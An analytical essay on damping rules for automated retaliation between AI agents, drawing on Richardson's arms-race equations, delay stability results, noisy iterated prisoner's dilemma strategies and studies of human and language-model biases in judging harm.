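# Should AI Agents Retaliate with Less Than They Receive? Damping Rules for Automated Conflict

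## How retaliation between two automated agents grows or dies out

Automated retaliation means letting software respond to a hostile act without a person approving each response. A program that guards a computer network can block or strike back at a machine that seems to be attacking it, and language models have played national leaders in simulated crises. When both sides use agents (programs that observe their surroundings and act on their own), a single mistake can start a series of reprisals that neither owner wanted. One agent responds to something it wrongly classifies as hostile, and the other classifies that response as hostile and retaliates in turn.

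One remedy is under-reciprocation, which means building agents to deliberately answer with less than they received, or only some of the time. Other people would have agents match exactly what they receive, announce small conciliatory steps, or work under external limits, and some would not automate the counterattack. Most of these ideas, along with the basic arithmetic, come from work on arms races and repeated games that predates the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, says the new element is the speed and scale that feedback loops between programs could reach outside high-frequency trading. In its example, which involves no hostility, many buyers' agents rush to the cheapest seller, the seller raises its price, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same.

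### Response multiplier and loop gain

Suppose two companies, A and B, each run a defensive agent, and a fault in A's agent interrupts B's service for 10 minutes. This is a provocation, meaning any act an agent perceives as hostile, whether or not anyone intended it. B's agent responds by interrupting A's service for some number of minutes, A's agent responds to that, and so on. An agent's response multiplier is the size of its response divided by the size of the provocation. If B's agent has a multiplier of 1, it responds to the 10-minute interruption with one of 10 minutes. With a multiplier of 0.8 it responds with 8 minutes, and with 1.2 it responds with 12.

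Over one round trip, from A to B and back, each agent scales the provocation by its own multiplier. The product of the two multipliers is the loop gain, G. After n round trips, a provocation of size x has become xGⁿ, so reprisals grow when G is above 1, stay the same size when it equals 1 and fade when it is below 1.

Because only the product of the two multipliers matters, one side can stop the growth alone. If A's multiplier is 1.2, B's must be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. But a modest discount may work very slowly. With B at 0.8, the gain is 0.96, and the reprisals take 17 round trips to fall by half. With B at 0.5, the gain is 0.6, and two round trips remove almost two thirds. A restrained agent can also fail to stop the growth if its opponent is aggressive enough. Multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 give a gain of 1.2, so the exchange grows. The discount B needs therefore depends on a number that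 A's designers chose and B can only estimate.

Whether retaliation grows or dies out depends as much on how an agent perceives provocations as on its rule for answering them. If B's sensors overstate every provocation by 25%, a rule of returning 80% results in exact matching, because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. People have a bias of this kind. When they try to match a push exactly, they push back harder, so their multiplier is above 1.

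### Rules that damp a series of reprisals

A damping rule is any rule that makes a series of reprisals shrink or stop. The table shows the replies that follow the accidental provocation of 10 units when both agents use the same rule. Reply 1 is B's answer to the accident, and reply 2 is A's answer to reply 1. The numbers are rounded.

| Rule on both sides | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 5 | Reply 9 | Reply 11 |
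|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplier of 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Match, minus 2 units | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier of 1.2, cap of 50 | 12 | 14.4 | 24.9 | 50 | 50 |

With exact matching, the 10-unit error passes back and forth for as long as the agents run, and a later accident adds to it.

With a multiplier of 0.8, each agent returns a fifth less damage than it received, and the eleventh reply is the first to fall below 1 unit. The replies never reach zero, but their damage adds up to a finite total of 40 units, which is still four times the damage of the original accident.

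Subtracting a fixed 2 units each time does better for this accident of 10, ending the exchange at the fifth reply after 20 units of reprisals. But it works slowly for large accidents, and one of 100 units would take fifty replies to die out. Against an escalating opponent, it can fail altogether. If B matches minus 2 while A's multiplier is 1.2, an accident that costs B less than 12 units fades and one that costs more than 12 grows. A proportional discount that works for a small accident also works for a large one.

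A cap limits the size of each reply, but it does not end the exchange unless something else brings the loop gain below 1. With a multiplier of 1.2 and a cap of 50 units, the replies grow until the ninth reaches the cap, and then both agents keep sending 50 units indefinitely. If the blows are dangerous enough, limiting the worst one may be the most valuable thing a rule can do.

An agent can also have a threshold below which it ignores a provocation. With exact matching and a threshold of 5, an accident of 4 units ends at once and an accident of 10 repeats forever. A threshold works well with a discount because it ends the long series of ever-smaller replies. With multipliers of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, the eleventh reply to an accident of 10 is the last. On its own, a threshold stops retaliation over small errors but not large ones. An opponent who discovers the threshold also learns how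 much harm it can do without provoking a reply.

Agents can also forgive at random. Suppose each agent has a four-in-five chance of answering any provocation, and matches it exactly when it does. The exchange then ends the first time either agent lets one pass. The expected number of replies is four, so the expected total is 40 units, the same as under the discount of a fifth. The actual total varies more, however, because the accident may draw no reply at all or the full 10 units may go back and forth a dozen times.

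An enforced delay doesn't change any of the sizes in the table. Two exact matchers that must wait an hour before each reply still repeat the 10 units forever, but they exchange 24 blows a day instead of the 86,400 they would exchange if they replied every second. The delay is useful because it allows time for a person to look at the logs, a correction to arrive, or the other side to explain. If nothing like this happens, the delay only slows the loop. In some systems a delay does harm, and explaining why requires a model in which hostility builds up and wears off over time.

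### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out and reviews, has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is the first side's reaction to the other's arms, and k is its defence coefficient. The term −ax is the restraining effect of the expense and weariness caused by its own arms, and a is its fatigue coefficient. The constant g is grievance, a standing ill will that pushes the first side's arms up even when the other side has none. The second side's defence coefficient, fatigue coefficient and grievance are l,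 b and h.

The two sides settle at a steady level if the product of their fatigue coefficients, ab, is greater than the product of their defence coefficients, kl. If ab is smaller, the steady level is unstable and the arms race can escalate without limit. If y stays fixed, x settles at (k/a)y + g/a, so each extra unit of arms on the other side eventually leads to k/a units in response. The other side's response multiplier is l/b. The product of the two multipliers is the loop gain, which is below 1 exactly when ab exceeds kl.

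The equations also show that a stable system settles above zero when grievances are positive, which the table leaves out. For two identical sides, the resting level is g/(a − k). With a grievance g of 1 and a fatigue coefficient a of 1, lowering the defence coefficient k from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the level from 5 to 2, but no discount brings it to zero while the grievance lasts. A sensor that constantly reports a little hostility where there is none would act as a grievance does. Under-reciprocation can then keep the conflict small, but ending it requires repairing the sensor.

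*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, covers two more cases relevant to agent design. In the first, both grievances are negative, so neither side has any aggressive intent, but an arms race can still break out because kl exceeds ab. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggression is this kind of defensiveness. In the second, each side reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own, rather than to the other's level as in the basic model. The system is then stable whatever the coefficients, provided there is some fatigue. Richardson thought this described nations poorly, because arms races do occur. It looks more attractive as a rule for software, since an agent that reacts to the gap takes its own actions into account.

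In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues tried a version in which each side reacts to changes in the other's hostility rather than to its level. Stability in their equations depends on whether the product of the two reaction coefficients exceeds 1. The system is stable if both sides answer an escalation with less than they received, and a restrained side can also compensate for an aggressive one.

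The model has a weak record of describing real states. Richardson's fit to European military spending before 1914 was very close but rested on four data points. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, found that the two sides' spending was independent in most of twelve supposed arms races, and they found no support for Richardson's form in the rest. Smith also considers the later evidence from spending over time limited, and Beckmann and colleagues' test on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea went against the model. The equations may describe software better than they describe governments. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That fits an agent with a fixed reply rule, though it may fit one built on a language model less well.

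### Which delays cause oscillation

Agents act on information that is already somewhat old. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, put such a lag into Richardson's equations, and Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, have corrected the result. In the version that both works study, each side adjusts to the other's arms and to its own arms as they stood a fixed time ago. The condition that ab exceeds kl is then no longer enough. The delay must also be shorter than

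π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

Hill's delay threshold was three times too long. In one of Faria and Martynyuk's examples, the fatigue coefficients are 2 and 1 and the defence coefficients are 3 and ¼, so the loop gain is 0.375, well within the stable range for a system without delay. But the system tolerates a delay of only π/5, or about 0.63 in the coefficients' unit of time. At any longer delay, the levels swing around the steady point without settling.

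Overshoot causes the swings. A side working from an outdated figure keeps building after its arms have passed the steady level, and later keeps cutting after they have fallen below it. In Faria and Martynyuk's reading, the two sides fall into a lasting cycle if hostility tapers off at high levels, and are likely to escalate out of control if it accelerates. For two identical sides, the delay threshold simplifies to π/(2(a + k)). A larger fatigue coefficient therefore shortens the delay the system can tolerate, even though it makes the undelayed system safer, so strong restraint can itself cause swings when it arrives late.

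Other delays slow the settling but do not prevent it. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) covers systems whose quantities cannot fall below zero and in which a rise in one quantity never pushes another down. It proves that, for a broad class of these systems, bounded delays in how the parts influence one another do not affect stability, even if the delays differ from part to part and change over time. Richardson's equations belong to that class when the grievances are not negative and each side feels its own fatigue at once. In that case, ab greater than kl is again enough for stability, however late each side learns what the other is doing.

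So the delay to worry about is the one in an agent's own restraint. Faria and Martynyuk draw the broader political conclusion that slow decisions alone can destroy a balance both sides want, but this depends on their assumption that a country reacts as late to its own burden as to its rival's arms. On this analysis, a designer can safely make an agent wait before striking back, because the wait delays only its reaction to the other side, provided the agent can still stand down immediately when its own activity is too high.

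In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two simple rule-based agents on a working 5G system with a simulated radio link. The agents' aims conflicted, though neither agent was hostile. One enlarged the share of radio capacity for urgent traffic whenever messages arrived late, and the other cut the total capacity to save energy whenever some of it lay idle. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue mathematically that such a pair cannot settle if both act on stale observations and the product of the slopes of their responses is above 1. In the experiment, the total capacity kept moving by an average of 8.4 blocks out of 51 after the first 40 seconds.

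Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then put an arbiter, a small program that vets every change, between the agents and the network. It accepted a change only if the shares still fitted within the total, if nobody had altered the same quantity in the past 8 seconds (the estimated delay around the loop was 7), and if the change was at least one block. The movement fell to 0.4 blocks. This gives little support for waits and thresholds, because 537 of the 548 changes that the arbiter refused broke the limit on the total, while 11 came too soon and none was too small. None of the experiment's four conditions ran the energy-saving agent alone, although only that agent moves the total. The swings may well come from the interaction, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude, but the comparison does not quite establish it. Urgent messages also missed their target more often with the arbiter, in 92.9% of measurement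 periods compared with 84.5% without it.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and noise

Hostility can take any value in Richardson's model, but much of the research on retaliation uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game with only two moves. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more in that round whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3.

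In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so defecting in one round can reduce a player's payoffs in later ones. Each player earns 3 points a round from steady cooperation, but averages only 2.5 if they take turns exploiting each other. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It is exact matching with only two possible moves, and it has the same weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern.

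Noise is the general term for such accidents, which are errors in carrying out or perceiving an act. Au and Nau distinguish two kinds. In a mis-implementation, a player means to cooperate but defects by accident, and the round is scored as a defection. In a misperception, a player makes the intended move but the other player misreads it, and the score still reflects the actual move. For a network agent, a mis-implementation could be a faulty command that takes down a neighbour's server, and a misperception could be a false alarm about a server that is running normally. The faulty command does damage that the victim might reasonably want to answer, whereas after a false alarm the first real harm is the reprisal. The 2005 tournament for which Au and Nau wrote their strategy used only mis-implementation, at a rate of one move in ten.

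It also matters who knows that an error has happened, and Au and Nau remark that earlier definitions of noise are often unclear on this. In a private accident, only the side that committed the hostile act knows it was unintended. That side could stop the reprisals by accepting the reply without answering it, or by convincing the other side that the act was a mistake. Au and Nau illustrate the second option with a story from a British officer's memoir of the First World War. British and German infantry were standing in the open on their parapets when a German salvo arrived. It hurt nobody, but both sides took cover and the British began to swear. A German soldier then climbed back up, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the British could believe him because his unit's earlier conduct fitted the explanation. An agent can easily send an apology, and one that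 had attacked on purpose could send the same words, so programs too would have to rely mostly on the record of past behaviour.

In the tournament, players received no notice when noise changed a move, even their own. Au and Nau describe a round in which one player chooses to cooperate, noise turns the move into a defection, and the other player defects on purpose. The first player's record shows that it cooperated and the other defected, while the second player's record shows that both defected.

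## Why each side can believe it only matched the other

The two players in Au and Nau's example kept different records because noise had changed a move. Even when every blow arrives as sent, two sides can disagree about who escalated if each misjudges the size of its own blows. The best-known evidence for this comes from people pressing on each other's fingers.

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of people. Each person rested their left index finger under a small lever with a force sensor on top. A motor started each trial by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 25 grams. That person then pressed the partner's finger for three seconds, the partner pressed back, and they continued taking turns. Each was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose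 in every pair, by an average of 3.2 N over eight turns, or 38% a turn.

Each person's response multiplier was 1.38, so the loop gain was about 1.9 and the force nearly doubled on every round trip. At that rate, 0.25 N becomes 0.25 × 1.38⁸, or about 3.3 N, after eight turns. Scientific American's *Can't Tickle Yourself?* reports that participants insisted they had followed the rule and supposed that the experimenters had secretly told the partner to double the force. That inference is reasonable for someone who believes their own replies were accurate, but it makes an honest partner appear to be cheating.

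### Sensory attenuation

To find the source of the error, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people one at a time. A motor pressed each participant's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 N, and the participant tried to reproduce that force on the same finger. Participants consistently used too much force when they pressed with their right index finger, but came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor. On a graph of reproduced force against original force, the line for direct pressing was 0.53 N higher and 49% steeper than the line for the joystick.

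The proposed explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations the body's movements will cause and partly discounts them. Psychologists call this sensory attenuation, and it would also explain why people cannot tickle themselves. When someone uses a joystick to control the pressure on their other hand, the link between movement and pressure is unnatural, so the brain makes no such prediction and the force feels as strong as it is.

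On a rival account, prediction sharpens touch, which seems dulled only because both fingers are touched at once. Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, compared the two accounts in three preregistered experiments with 30 people each. Participants used the right hand to trigger a 2 N tap on the left finger, then judged its strength. When the right finger struck a sensor above the left one, as if touching it, the tap felt weaker than an identical tap from the machine alone. When the right finger moved without striking anything, the tap felt no different from the machine's.

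The second experiment traced the earlier evidence for sharpening to its comparison condition, in which people prepared a movement and then held it back. Holding back makes a tap feel weaker, so taps during a real movement had seemed stronger by comparison. In the third experiment, the sensor retracted on a fifth of the trials without the participants' knowledge. They expected to make contact but didn't, and the tap still felt weaker, though by less. Simultaneous touch cannot explain that result, because only one finger was touched.

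The effect is therefore well supported, but its size varies widely with the method. In Job and Kilteni's experiments, a 2 N tap felt only about 0.2 N weaker. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two members of the 2003 team, report larger figures in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch*. They compared the forces people produced by pressing directly with the forces the same people produced through a slider or joystick. In one dataset of about 120 people, the direct forces were 1.61 times as large. In another, the ratio was 1.45 for young adults and 1.97 for older ones. They also found that the attenuation scales with the force rather than subtracting a fixed amount, so a proportional discount is the right kind of correction.

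### Whether the force keeps rising

Shergill's pairs started with a very light touch and stopped after eight turns. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, tried opening forces of up to 10 N and found that the multiplier falls as the force rises. Eight people working with a robot returned too much force below 2 N and too little above it. Sixteen pairs of people separated by a curtain did the same, so light and heavy exchanges converged. In the pair whose results they plot, the force settled at 2 to 3 N. Shergill's pairs ended at about that level, so they may have been approaching a plateau, and the 38% should not be projected beyond it. A discount would lower this plateau without bringing it to zero, as with the resting level in Richardson's equations.

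Takagi and colleagues also question whether the 2003 paper's second experiment explains its first. Someone pressing their own finger feels the force in both hands, while someone pressing a partner's finger feels it only in the finger that presses. This objection seems fair, and it makes the cause of the escalation at low forces less certain, though not the escalation itself.

Fifteen more pairs sat face to face with no curtain. In this group, 22 of the 30 people returned much less force than they had received, and the force quickly decayed. Either both partners in a pair did this or neither did. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the other person's gaze or the invasion of personal space may explain this, but they tested neither. The 2003 pairs also faced each other, according to Scientific American, but they escalated, though from a much lower starting force. So the same instruction to match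 exactly can produce a multiplier above or below 1, depending on conditions that nobody has fully identified.

### How large a corrective discount must be

Suppose that both sides do consistently return 1.38 times what they receive when they try to match it. If both correct for this, each must aim at 1/1.38, or about 0.72, of what feels equal to keep the exchange level, and lower still to make it fade. If only one side corrects, it must offset both sides' errors, so the exchange fades only if it aims below 1/1.38², or about 0.53. At that threshold, a person would feel they were returning about half of each push while actually returning about 72% of it.

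The table repeats the calculation for other biases. Its last column shows what a provocation of 10 units becomes after eight replies if both sides aim at 0.72 regardless of their true bias. The last three rows use Valè and colleagues' ratios as the multipliers of two people in an exchange, although the ratios were not obtained that way.

| Multiplier when trying to match | Aim below this if both correct | Aim below this if one corrects | Size after eight replies, both aiming at 0.72 |
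|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no bias) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 1.38 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 9.5 |
| 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 33 |
| 1.97 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 164 |

A discount corrects a bias only if someone has measured it. A discount just large enough to stop an exchange from escalating at a bias of 1.38 lets it grow sixteenfold at a bias of 1.97. The same discount cuts more than a quarter from every reply by an agent with no bias to correct. Such an agent may have other reasons to hold back, but they need a separate argument.

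### Giving and taking

People also answer unequally when they know the amounts exactly. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar and colleagues, 2008) compared giving with taking in five experiments using the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. According to Krakovsky's *How Conflicts Escalate*, some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it away, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. People repaid giving in like measure, but they responded more selfishly to taking, even when the resulting split was the same.

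Keysar told Krakovsky that people saw someone who gave them $50 as more generous than someone who took $30 from them, although the taker left them with $20 more. The takers did not realise how greedy they looked. When the players swapped roles, the new dictators were less generous in turn, and the selfishness grew with each swap. In Medical Xpress (2008), Keysar adds that people who feel slighted cannot imagine that the other person does not know how strongly they feel the slight.

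A more accurate sensor would have fixed the finger-pressing error, but it would not help here, because the players read the numbers correctly and disagreed about what the act meant. This is a problem for both exact matching and discounts. An agent could return 80% of the harm by its own accounting, and a human owner on the other side could still see an escalation if the original act only withheld something and the reply took something away.

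### Biases that software could have

The sensory attenuation in the pressing experiments does not carry over to software, because a program can log the size of its own actions as accurately as it logs anything else. But the arithmetic still applies to any agent that scores the harm it causes differently from the harm it receives, and there are ordinary reasons why an agent might.

One reason is that a company sees its own losses much better than its opponent's. When its service is interrupted, it knows about the lost orders and the staff who worked through the night, but it knows little about the harm its reply does to the other company. Suppose an agent registers all the harm it receives but only 70% of the harm it does. To record an equal reply, it must do 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the harm it suffered. Two such agents have a loop gain of about 2, so the harm roughly doubles each time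 both have replied, even though each agent's log shows an exact match. Aiming for a recorded reply of 0.7 times the harm received would correct this, but a designer would have to know the 70% figure to choose that target.

Agents also know their own plans but not the other side's. An agent can record its own strike as a response because its instructions contain the reason for it, but it can't see the reason for the other side's strike. This affects whether an agent treats an act as a provocation in the first place, so making the reply smaller only partly helps.

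The two sides' records can differ from the start when one side harms the other by accident and only that side knows it was an accident. If it leaves the accident out of its own record because it meant no harm, the first hostile act it records is the victim's reply. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents of this kind into simulated nuclear crises between language models. A multiplier of 0.72 would shrink the reprisals that follow an accident, but the two sides would still disagree about who started them.

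### What measurements of language models show

Nobody appears to have measured whether a language model rates harm differently when it causes the harm than when it is harmed. Several experiments from 2026 test related questions, and their results suggest different answers.

The closest study, *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is about blame for failures. Li and colleagues wrote 200 records of tasks that had gone wrong for ambiguous reasons. They showed each record to a model twice, once in the role of the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer, and asked whether the agent or its circumstances were at fault. In the 100 records of two agents working together, the six models blamed circumstances when in the agent's role but blamed the agent when reviewing in 23 to 31% of cases. The reverse happened in only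 3 to 10%, so random inconsistency cannot explain most of the shift. The bias was weaker in the records where the agent had been working for a human, and as low as 5% in GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues also reduced the shift by training a small model to argue both views before deciding. Where a designer can do this, it is better than estimating a discount to offset the bias.

Other work also finds that models judge their own conduct leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rated the same action as less risky when the conversation presented it as their own earlier output. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes models using group statistics in their own estimates but condemning a third party for doing the same. Neither paper involves a harm that a model could retaliate against.

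Some evidence suggests that models are not quick to see hostility. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraudulent billing. On a six-point scale, Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's intent to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, and four Claude models also rated it lower when the doctor reported the fraud. In a similar story about an insurance firm, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's written answers mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. But when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55 to 93% of its answers. Instructions that describe the other side as an adversary might have the same effect on a defensive agent, though Wu and Shi did not test that.

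In Payne's simulations without a deadline, GPT-5.2 also expected less aggression than its opponents showed. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) finds that the 14 models it covers often weigh a harm to others more than the same harm to oneself. If that carried over to an agent's own losses, it would push the multiplier below 1. However, the models were judging written phrases and had nothing at stake.

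A biased judgement may also not produce a biased reply. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game where larger rewards carried a larger risk of a shared loss. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. They claimed 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 for people in the same game. But this bias did not predict how far an agent moved towards its partner's choices, after the researchers controlled for how far apart the two agents' choices were. Unlike people, the agents also showed no detectable response to the partner's previous move. All the agents ran Llama-3.3-70B, so other models may behave differently.

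A direct test would not be hard to build. An experimenter could give a model an incident report in which another agent damages its service, and ask it to score the harm and choose an equal reply. The experimenter would then swap the roles, so that the model receives that reply and scores its harm. The ratio of the two scores would estimate the bias that a discount has to cancel. Okada and colleagues' result is a reason to check the replies the model sends as well as the scores it reports.

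## The case for answering with less than was received

Even an agent that measured every blow without bias could gain by returning less than it received, because accidents would still happen on both sides. This argument comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma with noise and rests only on self-interest. A player that lets some defections pass can score more over a long game than one that answers them all, because it spends fewer rounds in reprisals. The difficulty is to forgive often enough to end reprisals that began by accident, but not so often that the other player gains by defecting on purpose.

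### How one error traps two tit-for-tat players

After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Suppose A defects by mistake in round 10, which gives A 5 points and B none. In round 11, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, so B gets the 5 points. Round 12 repeats round 10, and each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

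A second accident can end the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting, for 1 point each a round, until a third accident. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player therefore cooperates half the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give this formula in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

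The error rate does not appear in that formula. When accidents are rarer, the trouble takes longer both to start and to end. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Errors do more damage in longer games, though. If each move has a chance ε of coming out wrong, each of two tit-for-tat players cooperates in round n with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2. With 1% errors, cooperation falls to 75% by about round 34 and to 57% by round 100. With 0.1% errors, it takes about 346 rounds to fall to 75%. Two governments might never have that many dealings over one dispute, but two programs that act every second would have them in about six minutes.

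So far, both players have moved simultaneously, but network agents would more often take turns. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) points out that an accident does more damage when they do. If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection, A copies B, and both keep defecting until the next accident. Each gets 1 point a turn, instead of the 2.5 they would average if they moved simultaneously. Later accidents switch the pair between unbroken cooperation and unbroken defection, so when errors are rare, the long-run average is about 2 points.

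### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Molander found that a player can add some of this unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. To calculate how much, let q be the chance of forgiving a defection. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator (5 points here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

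An opponent could defect once, gaining T − R, and then go back to cooperating. In the next round, the generous player punishes with probability 1 − q, in which case the opponent gets S instead of R. The opponent has no net expected gain as long as T − R is no more than (1 − q)(R − S), so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With these payoffs, the limit is one third.

An opponent could also defect in every round, earning T when forgiven and P when punished. This earns no more than cooperating as long as qT + (1 − q)P is no more than R, so q can be at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is one half. Because the generous player looks back only one round, every other pattern of defection averages out to a mixture of these two and plain cooperation. The largest safe chance of forgiving is therefore one third, the smaller of the two limits.

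The table compares several values of q. The second and third columns assume a 1% error rate and use the payoff formula from *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996). The last two columns assume no errors.

| Chance of forgiving | Cooperation between two such players | Points each earns per round | Points for an opponent who always defects | Points for an opponent who defects every other round |
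|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1/10 | 92% | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 2/3 | 99% | 2.98 | 3.67 | 3.50 |

If each player retaliates against two in three defections, an accidental defection leads to two reprisals on average, making three defections in all. So if 1% of moves go wrong, about 3% of moves are defections and 97% are cooperative. At the 10% error rate of the tournament that Au and Nau entered, the same rule would produce only 79% cooperation.

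Forgiving a tenth of defections provides most of the benefit. Forgiving more than a third adds almost nothing between two well-meaning players, but it makes deliberate defection profitable. If a player forgives half of all defections, an opponent who defects every other round averages 3.25 points per round, compared with 3 for always cooperating, while the forgiving player averages 2.

Even at exactly one third, the generous player can be harmed. An opponent who defects every other round still averages 3 points a round, so it loses nothing, while the generous player's average drops to 2.17. The formula guarantees that an opponent cannot gain by exploiting the generous player, which is enough if the opponent cares only about its own score. If the opponent might also want to do damage, a lower rate seems wiser. At one tenth, an opponent who defects every other round loses 0.35 points a round,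 and two generous players still cooperate 92% of the time.

The limit also depends heavily on the payoffs. If T rises from 5 to 5.5, the safe chance of forgiving halves to one sixth, and at 6 it is zero. If T falls to 3.5, the chance rises to four fifths. So the case for generosity weakens as the advantage from a single successful strike grows. A designer would need a rough idea of the other side's payoffs before choosing how often to forgive.

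The one-third rate also emerged from a simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, which Grim describes and repeats. Grim started with 121 strategies, all subject to error, each with its own chance of cooperating after the other side cooperated and after it defected. Strategies that scored well became more common in each generation. Those that nearly always defected took over at first. By the 250th generation, a strategy close to tit for tat had replaced them. It then gave way to strategies that forgave 10%, then 20% and finally 30% of defections, where the process stopped.

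Grim also found a weakness in the method. The strategy that forgives 30% had shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share before it recovered, so in a real population it would have died out. When Grim placed the strategies on a grid where each played only its neighbours, the best rate of forgiveness appeared to be two thirds. One third is therefore the right rate against an opponent free to choose any strategy, but other settings can favour other rates.

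### Contrition

A side playing generous tit for tat forgives a defection without knowing whether it was an accident. When only the side that defected knows it was an accident, contrition instead relies on that side to accept the reprisal.

Boerlijst and colleagues define the rule through each player's standing, which is good or bad. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects stays in good standing only if it was provoked, meaning that it was in good standing in the previous round and the other player was not. Contrite tit for tat cooperates unless it is provoked. If A defects by accident, A falls into bad standing. In the next round, B is provoked and defects, while A cooperates and regains good standing. Both then cooperate. The accident leads to exactly one reprisal, and each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6.

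Unlike generosity, contrition can't be exploited, because it still punishes every deliberate defection. But it fails when a player misperceives a move. Suppose A cooperates and B misreads the move as a defection, so B punishes A. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees B's move as unprovoked and punishes B in turn. From then on the two take turns defecting, each believing its own defections are justified.

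The table compares contrite tit for tat with Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Each cell gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The error happens in round 1.

| Round | Contrite, A defects by accident | Contrite, B misreads A's move | Pavlov, A defects by accident | Pavlov, B misreads A's move |
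|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, C | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Pavlov recovers from both kinds of error, but it is easy to exploit. Against an opponent who always defects, it cooperates every other round, and the opponent averages 3 points, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Pavlov also depends on the players moving simultaneously. Neill shows that when they take turns, one error sends two Pavlov players into a repeating six-turn cycle in which both players sometimes defect.

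Contrition can therefore help a defensive agent whose faulty command takes down a neighbour's server, provided the agent finds out that the command went wrong. It does not help with false alarms, and it would have been useless in the tournament that Au and Nau entered, because players did not learn when noise had changed their own moves.

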